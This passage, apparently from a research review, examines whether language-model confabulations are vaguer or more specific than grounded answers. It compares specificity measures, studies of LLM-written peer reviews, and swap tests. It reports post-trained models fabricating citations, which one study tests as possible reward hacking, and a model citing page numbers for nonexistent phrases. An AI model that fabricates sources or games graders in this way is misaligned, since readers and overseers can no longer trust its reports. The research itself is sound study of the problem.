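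If they are right, there is little reason to expect missing knowledge to produce vague text, because the model would have no internal signal that the knowledge was missing. Wang and colleagues' findings about surnames give this some support. But the success of an external checker doesn't show that incentives have no effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during training and found that moderate rewards could substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only outside checks can eliminate hallucination if the claim means that incentives hardly matter, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that incentives can't remove every error.

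In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the incentive explanation on fabricated citations, a highly specific kind of invention. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in training while moving away from what the reward was meant to capture. Models may learn to produce answers that look well sourced because the people and programs that grade them seldom check the sources. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models, some fresh from pretraining and some after various stages of post-training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it.

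Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the others, and a comparison with prompts that asked for equally long answers suggested that length alone didn't explain the increase. However, Naboulsi had predicted before collecting any data that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and that didn't happen. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because models that had only learned to follow instructions might produce the same results. Whatever the cause, these post-trained models were much more likely than the pretrained ones to fill gaps in their knowledge with precise details.

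Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a practical objection to changing the grading. It accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would make chatbots worse to use. Some people in Yaniv and Foster's study preferred a narrow wrong range to a wide correct one. If chatbot users share this preference, developers have a reason to keep models specific even if every benchmark changes.

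Whether vagueness or detail signals confabulation therefore depends on how the model was trained and scored. If its developers gave credit for answers that were true but coarse, the model should become vaguer as its knowledge runs out. If they rewarded only exact answers, it should keep giving exact answers even when it lacks the knowledge, and its vague replies may then come mostly from questions where vagueness is appropriate. Further training can also move a model from one pattern to the other, so even a rate measured on an earlier version of the same model may suggest the opposite of what is true for the current one.

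## Measures of how specific a text is

Testing whether confabulated answers are vaguer or more detailed than well-founded ones requires a measure of detail. In the experiments on lying, people read and rated each statement. That is slow for thousands of answers, so researchers have written programs that score text automatically. The main programs measure different things and sometimes rank the same two sentences differently for specificity.

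### Scoring a sentence by its words

*Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity* (Li and Nenkova, 2015) introduced SpeciTeller, a program that scores each sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (detailed). In the examples on the University of Pennsylvania's page for the program, a sentence beginning "Evidence of widespread cheating has surfaced in several states" scores 0.05, and one about suspicious erasures at 40 schools in California scores 0.90.

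Li and Nenkova took the program's training examples from pairs of neighboring sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* in which the second illustrates the first. In one pair, the first sentence gives an art dealer's spending for the year, and the second describes a single auction where his gallery bought seven works, including a Picasso. They labeled the first sentence of each pair general and the second specific, which gave them 2,796 examples.

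One half of SpeciTeller learned from simple features, such as the number of words, the share of numbers and capital letters, and how rare the words are. The other half learned from the kinds of words in the sentence. The two halves then took turns labeling new sentences for each other to learn from, adding about 34,000 in total. On 885 news sentences that people had labeled, SpeciTeller was right 81.58% of the time, compared with 54.58% for always guessing "specific".

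A SpeciTeller score is the probability that a sentence belongs in the "specific" group, not a measure of how much detail it contains. Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, found that SpeciTeller's scores for tweets bunched up near 0 and 1, whereas human raters placed most tweets in the middle. Their own program also learns from labeled news sentences, but it adapts to a new kind of text using unlabeled examples. They train it to give a sentence similar scores after different random changes, such as deleted words, and to spread its scores about as widely as human ratings.

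Ko and colleagues tested the programs on 845 to 984 sentences from each of three sources. Paid online workers had rated the sentences from 1 (very general) to 5 (very specific). The table shows rank correlations with those ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the sentences in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| | Tweets | Yelp reviews | Film reviews |
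|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.445 | 0.676 | 0.581 |
| SpeciTeller | 0.553 | 0.633 | 0.575 |
| Ko and colleagues' program | 0.676 | 0.750 | 0.702 |

On two of the three sources, simply counting the words worked better than SpeciTeller.

### The problem with length

Word count correlates with human ratings of specificity at between 0.45 and 0.68 across these three sources and a set of news sentences that Ellinger and colleagues also examined. Longer sentences usually do contain more detail, so the raters aren't mistaken, but the correlation makes comparisons between known and confabulated answers hard to interpret. If a model writes 40-word sentences when it is confabulating and 20-word sentences when it knows the answer, the confabulations may get higher specificity scores mostly because they are longer. Length was misleading in the same way for the false memories of the yield sign.

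Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing sentences of equal length, or by checking how much a score adds once they know the length. Ko and colleagues did something similar with two versions of a chatbot trained on film subtitles. They trained the first without the examples that had the shortest replies, and the second without the same number of examples that had the least specific replies. They also adjusted the two versions so that their replies were equally long on average. Human judges found the second version's reply more informative 38.9% of the time and the first version's 29.0% of the time, with the rest ties. This suggests that the program's scores contain some information that word count doesn't.

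### Granuscore

Granuscore, which Ellinger and colleagues introduced in May 2026, measures granularity instead of the amount of detail. Higher scores mean coarser references. These are their scores for five sentences about Tony Hawk:

| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.32 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.34 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.77 |
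| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.53 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.60 |

The program calculates a score in five steps:

1. It picks out the phrases that refer to something, such as "Tony Hawk" and "San Diego", and drops words like "was" and "in".
2. It turns each phrase into a point in a mathematical space (an embedding). The model that does this learned from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. It places general concepts near the center of the space and specific ones farther out, so "sportsman" should be closer to the center than "skateboarder".
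3. It measures how far the point is from the center. It also compares the point with 999 anchors, which are entities that Ellinger and colleagues picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. The anchors help show which part of the space the phrase is in, as well as how far out it is.
4. A set of decision trees combines these measurements into a raw score. The trees learned from GRANOLA-EQ, a collection of questions with answers at several levels, such as a city, a state and a country.
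5. The program converts the raw score to a percentile by comparing it with the scores of about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A phrase with a score of 40 is coarser than about 40% of them.

A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores. For a longer text, the program drops the coarsest fifth of the sentences and averages the scores of the rest.

Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore on questions from GRANOLA-EQ whose answers had not appeared in training. It put two answers to the same question, such as "San Diego" and "California", in the right order 89.03% of the time. For pairs of answers drawn from anywhere in the test set, such as "skateboarder" and "California", it was right 83.76% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, and counting words did hardly any better. Distance from the center alone scored 87.86% and 80.82%, so most of the method's success comes from the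 arrangement of the space, and the anchors and trees add only one to three points.

It isn't obvious whether "skateboarder" or "California" is more specific. The answers in GRANOLA-EQ came from a language model that listed coarser and coarser answers to each question, and Ellinger and colleagues spread each list evenly over a scale from 1 to 4. "England" appears 487 times in the data, at levels from 1 to 4 depending on the question. Granuscore gives "England" the same score every time, so it can't match all of these labels. People checked the dataset, but Ellinger and colleagues did not compare Granuscore with human judgments of granularity.

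They also tried it on 978 scientific papers, expecting introductions to use broader terms than related work sections, which name particular methods and datasets. The introduction used broader terms in 68.71% of the papers. That figure is slightly inflated because they used the same papers to choose among more than 60 ways of averaging the scores. Simple averaging gave 67.48%.

Granuscore overlaps only partly with specificity. In four sets of sentences, length alone explained between 24% and 52% of the variation in human ratings of specificity, and adding Granuscore raised the share explained by 4 to 12 percentage points. Some difference is expected because Granuscore is an average, so extra detail doesn't necessarily lower it. In the earlier example of the skateboarder who won the competition, the added phrase "a new record" is fairly coarse and might raise the score.

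### Counting how many others a claim would fit

A third kind of measure, the closest to the idea of generic text, is how far a claim narrows down the set of things it could be describing. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use this kind of measure in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* to see how much information remains when a program replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones.

To score the claim "Alan Turing was born in London", they remove the name and count how many people "was born in London" is true of. If N is the number of people in total and n is the number who fit, the information in the claim is

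log₂(N / n) bits

Each bit halves the number of people a claim could be about. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The first number is about 608 times the second, and log₂ 608 is about 9.2, so the claim that someone was born in London carries about 9.2 bits.

| Claim | People who fit | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 | 0 |
| was born in England | 135,340 | 6.5 | 0.28 |
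| was born in London | 20,313 | 9.2 | 0.39 |
| (anything true of exactly one person) | 1 | 23.6 | 1 |

The last column gives the score Goren and colleagues report, which is the number of bits divided by the 23.6 bits needed to single out one person. This puts claims about people on the same scale as claims about smaller groups, such as rivers. To score a whole text, they split it into atomic claims, remove duplicates and add up the scores. Overlapping claims that aren't duplicates, such as "was born in London" and "was born in England", each count in full, even though the second adds nothing to the first.

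This calculation applies the swap test to everyone in the database at once. It resembles the formula log p(y|x) − log p(y), but that formula depends on how often a model would *write* a phrase about other people, while this one depends on how many other people the phrase is *true* of. The difference matters for invented details such as the imaginary chemist's birthday, September 30, which scored zero on the earlier formula. It would score about 8.5 bits here, since only about one person in 365 was born on that day.

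The formula also has no finite value when a detail is true of nobody, such as having studied at a university that the model invented, because n is then zero. The score rises as n gets smaller, so very rare facts and near-impossible ones both get high scores for informativeness.

The counts are also rough, because an AI agent turns each claim into a database query and Wikidata covers only a small, unrepresentative part of the world's population. Goren and colleagues checked 500 claims against estimates from a second AI agent with web access, and 100 of those against estimates from a person. The Pearson correlations were 0.75 and 0.80. About half the scores were within 0.05 of the estimates, but the average error was 0.135 against the agent and 0.113 against the person, which is about as large as the difference in score between "was born in London" and "was born in England". The measure is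 therefore more reliable for totals over many claims than for deciding which of two similar claims is more specific.

### Where the measures disagree

Two programs that measure specificity should rank the same sentences in roughly the same order. D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias tested this in *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026), using about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. They compared SpeciTeller with a later version of Ko and colleagues' program, which they retrained three times for each set of texts. The table gives the average scores and the rank correlation between the two programs.

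| | SpeciTeller | Later version of Ko and colleagues' program | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.510 |
| Python reference | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.443 |
| GitHub documentation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.070 |
| Ansible documentation | 0.43 | 0.37 | −0.066 |

On the GitHub and Ansible documentation, the two programs' rankings were almost unrelated. They also disagreed about whole collections. SpeciTeller rated Wikipedia as more specific than the GitHub documentation, while the other program rated it as less specific. Removing web addresses, headings and other clutter didn't make the programs agree, nor did comparing sentences of equal length.

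Some of the disagreement may come from problems with one program. The original 2019 model was no longer available, and the later version's correlations on the three original sources were 0.26 to 0.61, below the published 0.68 to 0.75. The later version was also unstable, with average scores of 0.42, 0.07 and 0.36 after three rounds of training on the same Python documentation. But Ko and colleagues found that SpeciTeller also has weaknesses on unfamiliar text, so there is no good reason to treat its ranking as the correct one.

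D'Antonio and colleagues also asked three people to rate the specificity of 40 sentences from the GitHub documentation and 40 from the Ansible documentation. SpeciTeller's rank correlation with the combined ratings was 0.715 for GitHub and 0.480 for Ansible. Granuscore, with its scale reversed so that finer references scored higher, had correlations of 0.017 and 0.612. It thus had almost no correlation with the ratings for GitHub but may have done better than SpeciTeller for Ansible. The samples were small, and the raters often disagreed. The researchers also deliberately included sentences with extreme SpeciTeller scores, which probably makes SpeciTeller look better than it is.

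A score could still be useful for practical decisions even if its exact meaning is unclear. To test this, D'Antonio and colleagues had two language models write three versions of each of the same 60 sentences, with instructions to make the sentence more specific, make it less specific or keep its specificity about the same. The researchers then used SpeciTeller to pick the version whose score had changed in the way they wanted. One researcher, who couldn't see the scores, judged whether each version had changed as requested.

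| Model that wrote the revisions | First version was right | SpeciTeller's pick was right | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 43 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 11.7 (1.7 to 21.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 5.0 (−6.7 to 16.7) |

Ranking by score helped for Gemma, mostly on requests for more detail. For GPT-OSS-120B, the result is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or some harm. A single person judged the two sets in separate sessions, so the difference in results may not come from the models. Still, a score that works on one model's writing may not work on another's. A finding that confabulated answers are more specific is worth checking with a second measure.

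### A true date and a false one

None of the measures checks whether a detail is true. For example, Amelia Earhart, the American aviator, was born on July 24, 1897. Here is that fact alongside a false version and a vaguer true one. The numbers of people who fit each version are made up, but the bits are calculated from those numbers and Wikidata's total.

| Sentence | Words | People who fit | Bits |
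|---|---|---|---|
| Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897. (true) | 8 | 150 | 16.3 |
| Amelia Earhart was born on July 27, 1892. (false) | 8 | 130 | 16.5 |
| Amelia Earhart was born in the 1890s. (true) | 7 | 500,000 | 4.6 |

The false date scores slightly higher than the true one only because slightly fewer people in this example share it. SpeciTeller should also give the first two sentences nearly the same score, because they have the same number of words, numerals, capital letters and commas. Any difference would come from small variations in how the program treats the particular numbers. Granuscore scores "Amelia Earhart" and the date separately and then averages the two scores, so the result doesn't depend on whether the date belongs to her.

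A small edit can raise a SpeciTeller score. D'Antonio and colleagues tested a sentence from the Ansible documentation about displaying how long a computer has been running. To make it more specific, they added an example, "02d 23h 58m 59s", and accidentally typed "such as" twice before it. The score rose from 0.277 to 0.595. Any other string of digits in the same format would probably have raised it by about as much.

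A reader who trusted the most specific sentence would therefore be as likely to choose the false date as the true one, and would prefer either to the correct decade. Factual precision has the opposite weakness, because the correct decade counts as much as the correct date. Specificity scores are still useful for research because they don't depend on truth. A study can use one to measure detail, check the facts separately, and then test whether detail and accuracy are related, as Ellinger and colleagues do with answers to factual questions.

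## Comments on a supplied document

Generic text should be most revealing when a model has a document to work from. A model given a full report has plenty of specific material to draw on and doesn't need to have learned anything about the report in training. If its comments would fit any other report, it probably made little use of this one.

Most of the evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers criticize a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Some journals and conferences make these reviews public, so researchers can give a language model the same paper and compare its criticisms with those of experts.

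### Reassigning reviews to other papers

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test on thousands of reviews. They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the *Nature* family and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, before the human reviews appeared, so the model could not have memorized them.

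GPT-4 then turned each review, human or machine, into a list of separate criticisms and looked for pairs that made the same point. The researchers kept only the pairs it rated as at least "strongly related". They also judged 12,035 possible pairs themselves. They agreed with about 78% of GPT-4's matches, and GPT-4 had found about 88% of the matches they identified.

On the *Nature*-family papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms matched one from a given human reviewer. But GPT-4 might have produced these matches without using the papers. If every GPT-4 review included a request for more data, and human reviewers often make that request, many of its criticisms would match.

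To test this, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's review of one paper with the human reviews of another. The second paper came from the same journal and broad category, such as biological sciences, for the *Nature* family, and from the same year's conference for ICLR. The table shows the share of criticisms that matched.

| | GPT-4 and a human reviewer, same paper | GPT-4 and a human reviewer, different papers | Two human reviewers, same paper |
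|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

The overlap almost disappeared after the swap. If GPT-4's reviews had been generic, the first two columns would have been nearly equal. About one match in ten remained at ICLR, compared with about one in seventy for the *Nature* family. The ICLR rate may be higher because machine learning papers attract many of the same complaints.

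The result is most informative about the criticisms that matched those of human reviewers. About 42% of GPT-4's criticisms of the *Nature*-family papers matched none of the reviewers' criticisms, and those could have been original, wrong or generic. The test could overlook many generic remarks, because a remark too vague to match a specific human criticism would count as a miss both before and after the swap.

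The swaps were also fairly easy to detect. "Biological sciences" covers both coral reefs and cancer drugs, and a model that had read only a title mentioning mice could ask whether the result holds in humans. That question would fit the original paper but not one about coral. The experiment therefore shows that the matching criticisms depended on the paper, but not that they depended on its details. GPT-4 also received only the beginning of the longer papers, a little over half of an average *Nature*-family paper.

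A comment can depend on the paper and still be too vague to help its authors. Liang and colleagues also sent 308 researchers GPT-4's reviews of papers they had submitted. About 64% thought the review was more specific than those of at least some human reviewers, but one complained that the reasons it gave were "too vague and not domain specific".

### Generic reviews from models that had the paper

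A later comparison was less favorable. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, read 32 reviews of five ICLR papers, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. The human reviews usually mentioned particular sections, tables, figures or results, while GPT-4o's did not. None of GPT-4o's reviews named a specific related work, and most repeated very similar generic criticisms that the papers' human reviewers hadn't made.

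Yu and colleagues suggest that models and people make similar high-level comments, which could explain the overlap that Liang and colleagues found. That can explain only part of the overlap, because comments general enough to fit every paper would have kept matching after the swap.

Small models had the same problem. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 13 researchers to rate individual comments on their own papers. The comments came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download; GoodPoint, a version of it trained further on human comments that authors had accepted and acted on; and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

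| | Average specificity rating | Comments the authors considered valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.89 | 41.5% |
| GoodPoint | 3.50 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.42 | 72.3% |

The more specific a model's comments were, the more often the authors agreed with them. This fits both forms of the claim, but it only compares three models with each other. A better model may be both more specific and more accurate, and the averages don't show whether any one model's specific comments were more accurate than its generic ones. Vagueness may also have lowered the validity ratings directly. One author wrote that a comment from Qwen3-8B wasn't specific enough "to make revision or judge whether it is valid or not".

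The models' comments also included requests for things that were already in the paper. Authors pointed to existing content in response to 4.6% to 24.2% of the model comments they considered invalid, depending on the model, compared with 1.3% of such comments from human reviewers. These requests can be very specific. For example, a comment might request a test of one named component of the authors' method when that test is in the appendix. The comment would apply only to that paper, but it would still show that the model had missed part of it.

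### Reviews that cite more than people do

By 2026, at least one model was writing reviews full of references to specific parts of the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR and counted how often each review mentioned a numbered figure, table, section or equation. The table shows the sum of these four counts, adjusted for length, and the average Granuscore for the full text of the reviews. A lower Granuscore means finer-grained feedback.

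| | References per review | Words per review | References per 1,000 words | Granuscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113.0 | 3,447 | 33 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4 | 2,579 | 11 | 70.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.4 | 1,893 | 0.2 | 70.1 |
| Human reviewers | 1.3 | 454 | 3 | 68.4 |

Even after adjusting for length, GPT-5 cited the paper about eleven times as often as the human reviewers did. Part of the gap comes from the instructions, which told all three models to cite sections, figures and tables and to keep only their "least generic points". But Llama 4 Scout largely did not follow these instructions. The count may also miss some human references, because it looked for words such as "Figure" followed by a number, and people often write "Fig. 3" or "line 214".

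Fichtl and colleagues also searched for stock criticisms that could apply to almost any machine learning paper, such as complaints about "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on the chosen settings). The most common one appeared in 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, 24 of Qwen's and 8 of GPT-5's. No stock criticism appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. On a second set of 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, five of Llama's reviews broke down into strings of empty praise. One ended with 64 short sentences, including "The study will improve clinical practice."

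All of these models had received the paper, so a generic review doesn't show that a model lacked it. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 wrote very different reviews of the same documents, so how generic a review is depends heavily on the model. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote a generic review can't tell whether the model never received the paper or usually writes that way.

Frequent references to a paper also don't show that a model used it well. The count did not measure whether the references were correct, and in the audit by Parekh and colleagues, Gemini gave page numbers for phrases that appeared nowhere in the papers. Better evidence that GPT-5 used the papers is that its reviews included 46% of the human criticisms that Fichtl and colleagues' program classed as essential, compared with 26% for Qwen and 22% for Llama. GPT-5 made a median of 36 criticisms, compared with 11 for human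 reviewers, but when the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 still covered about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another human reviewer did.

Qwen's reviews show that frequent references to a paper don't guarantee sound judgment of it. Qwen cited the papers nearly four times as densely as human reviewers did, but its overall ratings barely correlated with theirs (0.13, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5). On average, Qwen rated accepted papers only 0.09 points higher than rejected ones on a ten-point scale, while human reviewers rated them 1.53 points higher.

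### When specific reviews are less faithful

*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how specific reviews were with how faithful they were, meaning whether the evidence supports what they say. If specificity were a good sign that a review was based on the paper, the most specific reviews should also be the most faithful. People with peer-review experience read four reviews of each of 40 papers. One was by a human reviewer, and three were by language models given an ordinary prompt, a revised prompt, or the revised prompt plus human reviews of other papers as examples.

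The judges most often chose the revised-prompt review as the most specific, but human reviews did best on faithfulness. The revised prompt had called for the kind of detail that makes a review look well grounded, including a concrete comparison and mentions of particular equations, figures or settings.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the prompt's detail requirements separately from its style instructions. The "detail only" prompt required references to the paper and at least one number from it. The "style only" prompt asked for a natural human tone and told the model not to force in references or numbers. Specificity measures references grounded in the paper, and faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1.

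| Prompt | Specificity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | 7.2 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary | 15.0 | 0.56 |
| Revised (style and detail) | 41.8 | 0.52 |
| Detail only | 47.4 | 0.50 |

More specific comments were less faithful to the document. One likely reason is that a mild general remark, such as "the experiments are somewhat limited", is easier to support than a claim about a particular table.

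But the evidence for a trade-off is mixed. The last three faithfulness scores differ little compared with the variation among individual reviews. The pattern was also weaker when the models received human reviews of other papers. In a separate check of individual claims, Chen and colleagues found that the revised prompts led to fewer unsupported or uncheckable claims. The safest conclusion is that asking for detail reliably produced more of it in the models working from the paper alone, but didn't reliably make the reviews more faithful.

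### Generic and unsupported replies in conversation

A reply that doesn't use the supplied document can be generic or contain unsupported details. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) counted the two separately in conversations where one speaker has a short passage of background information, often from Wikipedia, and should use it to reply. Two linguists labeled 200 replies from each source. They labeled a reply generic if it was vague and conveyed no facts, such as "Sounds good", and a hallucination if the passage did not support all of it.

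The table gives the results for one collection of conversations, Wizard of Wikipedia. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model, DoHA processes the passage separately from the conversation, and CTRL was trained to stay close to the passage. Each generic share is 100% minus the other two columns.

| | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 32.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 15.3% | 3.5% |
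| DoHA | 68.5% | 19.8% | 11.7% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 61.5% | 2.5% |

When GPT-2 failed to stick to the passage, it nearly always added something instead of giving a generic reply. Given a passage on cinematography, for example, it replied, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now." Treating generic replies as the warning sign would have caught only about 4% of the GPT-2 replies that the passage didn't fully support. On two other collections of conversations, generic replies were also far less common than unsupported ones for all three models.

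These figures are higher than the models' actual error rates because the linguists counted opinions, feelings and even true facts as hallucinations if the passage didn't contain them. The models had also learned from human replies that were mostly unsupported in the same sense, so they were partly imitating those replies when they invented things. The label "generic" was narrower than the swap test's use of the word, since it would have excluded a factual sentence that fits many passages.

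CTRL had a different problem. In 42% of its replies, it stuck to the passage but failed to respond properly to the other speaker, mostly because it copied large parts of the passage. Swapping the passage and, separately, the conversation would show that these replies depended on the passage but hardly on what the other person had said.

### How to run a swap test

Other scores can also look good while a model ignores its input. Hong and Košecká (2026) give an example from outside text in *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production*, where they studied programs that turn written sentences into the movements of a signing avatar. A common score for these programs compares the generated movements as a group with the real ones as a group, but doesn't check whether each movement matches its sentence. On one set of American Sign Language videos, the program with the best score started from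 almost the same pose whatever the sentence was.

Hong and Košecká instead divided the distance between each output and its correct target by its distance from a randomly chosen target. A ratio near 1 means the output is no closer to the right movement than to a random one. The programs scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on these videos, while a second human performance of the same sentence scored about 0.85. Two programs produced movements that varied more from sentence to sentence than real signing did, but came no closer to the right ones. Varied output, like detailed text, may have little to do with the input.

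For written comments, a swap test could work as follows:

1. Ask the model to comment on each document in a set, using the same prompt.
2. Pair each document with another on the same narrow topic, so that a title alone wouldn't reveal which one a comment belongs to. Researchers use similarly close comparisons to test written explanations of a model's internal activations.
3. Split the comments into separate points and keep only the criticisms. Broad praise matches too easily. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, a single broad compliment from Llama matched six different strengths that human reviewers had named.
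4. Show a judge each point with its own document and, separately, with the paired document, without revealing which is which. The judge decides whether the point is true of each.
5. Do the same with comments by human experts, because even good reviews contain some general points.

Each point then falls into one of four groups:

| | True of the paired document | Not true of the paired document |
|---|---|---|
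| True of its own document | Generic | Specific to this document |
| Not true of its own document | Wrong, and perhaps based on what such documents usually say | Wrong, and perhaps invented |

The swap requires no extra comments from the model, but it doubles the judging. With 100 documents and five points on each, the judge makes 1,000 decisions instead of 500, which would take an expert about 83 hours at five minutes each. Liang and colleagues avoided most of this work by using existing human reviews and having GPT-4 do the matching.

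Fichtl and colleagues matched criticisms in two ways, using a language model that had read the paper and a small program that only measured how similar two criticisms were in meaning. The two methods gave almost the same average coverage of human criticisms, 0.37 and 0.36, but often matched different criticisms. The small program would therefore be suitable for comparing models but not for deciding whether a particular comment is generic.

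A language model may also be a poor judge of genericness when asked about it directly. Mun and colleagues had a language model rewrite good human comments so that each had a single fault, such as being inaccurate or rude, and then asked a judge model to name the fault. The judge was right at least 94% of the time for four of the faults, but only 62.5% when the rewrite had removed everything specific to the paper. A model may find it easier to say whether a point is true of two particular documents, but researchers should still check a sample of its answers by hand.

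The test can miss invented details that fit only one document. For example, a model might write that a trial of a heart drug "excludes patients over 80 from Table 4" when the table includes them. The comment wouldn't fit most other papers, so a judge who asked only whether it seemed to be about this one would pass it. The judge in step 4 therefore has to check whether each point is true, which is the slowest part of the work.

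The test can also mislabel sound general advice. "Report how much the results vary between runs" is good advice for many papers, and a model might give it only after checking that this paper omits this information. If the paired paper has the same gap, the test will label the advice generic. To find out whether the advice depends on the paper, one can add the missing information and see whether the model still gives the advice.

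In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) edited papers in a similar way, but added errors, inserting 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers, one per copy, to check whether machine reviews noticed them. Because the topic and nearly all of the text stayed the same, a model could not find the contradiction by knowing what such papers usually say. The review programs were less likely to notice contradictions further from a paper's main claims. A review that correctly describes the contradiction must have drawn on the edited text. A missed contradiction doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage, since it may have processed the passage without recognizing the conflict.

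## True and false answers to factual questions

A model asked a factual question without a document to consult can draw only on what it learned in training. If a wrong answer is a sign that the model lacked the fact, researchers can check whether wrong answers are vaguer than right ones. Studies so far give little evidence that they are, and the measures that best detect false answers don't use detail.

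### Length as a clue

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detection methods, found that false answers tended to be longer than true ones. The researchers gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, about 11,600 questions from three public collections. The prompts asked for concise answers and, for the results below, included five examples of the expected format. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, graded each reply against the correct answer.

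The table gives the average AUROC over the three collections.

| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length over repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

When a false answer was paired with a true one, the false answer was longer about two times out of three. Measuring length therefore did almost as well as semantic entropy, which requires the model to answer each question ten more times. Semantic entropy also correlated with length (0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral), so the two methods may detect many of the same errors.

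This result counts against both forms of the claim if longer answers are more detailed, but length is only a rough measure of detail. "Paris" is shorter than "one of the larger cities in the north of the country" but far more specific. The prompts asked for concise answers, so many correct replies would have been only a word or two long, and a longer reply did not necessarily contain more information.

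The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations. "I'm sorry, but I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than "Paris" and contains no detail about the question. If the models often refused, refusals could account for part of the AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69. The researchers suggest that false answers may also be longer because a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent, or because one mistake leads to more.

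Answer length had also distorted earlier research on detection. Many studies graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the correct one, and counted any answer that scored below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the correct answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so the answer scores 0.29 and is counted as a hallucination. A detector that flags long answers is then marked correct for flagging it.

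This made some detectors look much better than they were. One common method flags answers containing words to which the model assigned low probability. On Mistral's answers to one of the collections, without the five examples, the method's AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE-L grading but only 0.58 with GPT-4o mini grading. The results for length in the table use GPT-4o mini's grades, so word overlap doesn't explain them.

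### How fine the answers were

Ellinger and colleagues measured detail more directly, using Granuscore to score how specific the references in each answer were. They asked five openly available models 16,689 questions from four public collections, and ran one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each answer could be up to five sentences long. GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, graded the answers as correct, wrong or not attempted.

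The table gives the average Granuscores, and lower numbers mean finer references.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Correct answer in the collection | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

The wrong answers were slightly finer than the correct ones, by 3.6 points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wrong answers tended to be vaguer. But the questions that led to wrong answers were also finer, by 4.7 points. An answer often repeats part of its question, as "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" repeats "Tony Hawk", so the difference between the answers may come entirely from the questions.

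The collections also differed in difficulty. The models averaged about 5% correct on one and 43% on another, and they did worse on collections whose correct answers were more specific. Comparing all the wrong answers with all the correct ones therefore partly compares hard collections with easy ones. A better test would compare correct and wrong answers to the same question.

The wrong answers scored 20.2 points coarser than the collection's answers, while the correct ones scored only 10.2 points coarser. But most of this difference could arise without any change in how vaguely the models wrote. Suppose every model's answer contained one phrase with the same score as the collection's answer and another that scored 80. If the collection's answer scored 59.4, the model's answer would average 69.7, a gap of 10.3 points. If the collection's answer scored 45.8, the model's answer would average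 62.9, a gap of 17.1 points.

Ellinger and colleagues found that the size of this gap predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so a reader couldn't use the gap to decide whether to trust a reply.

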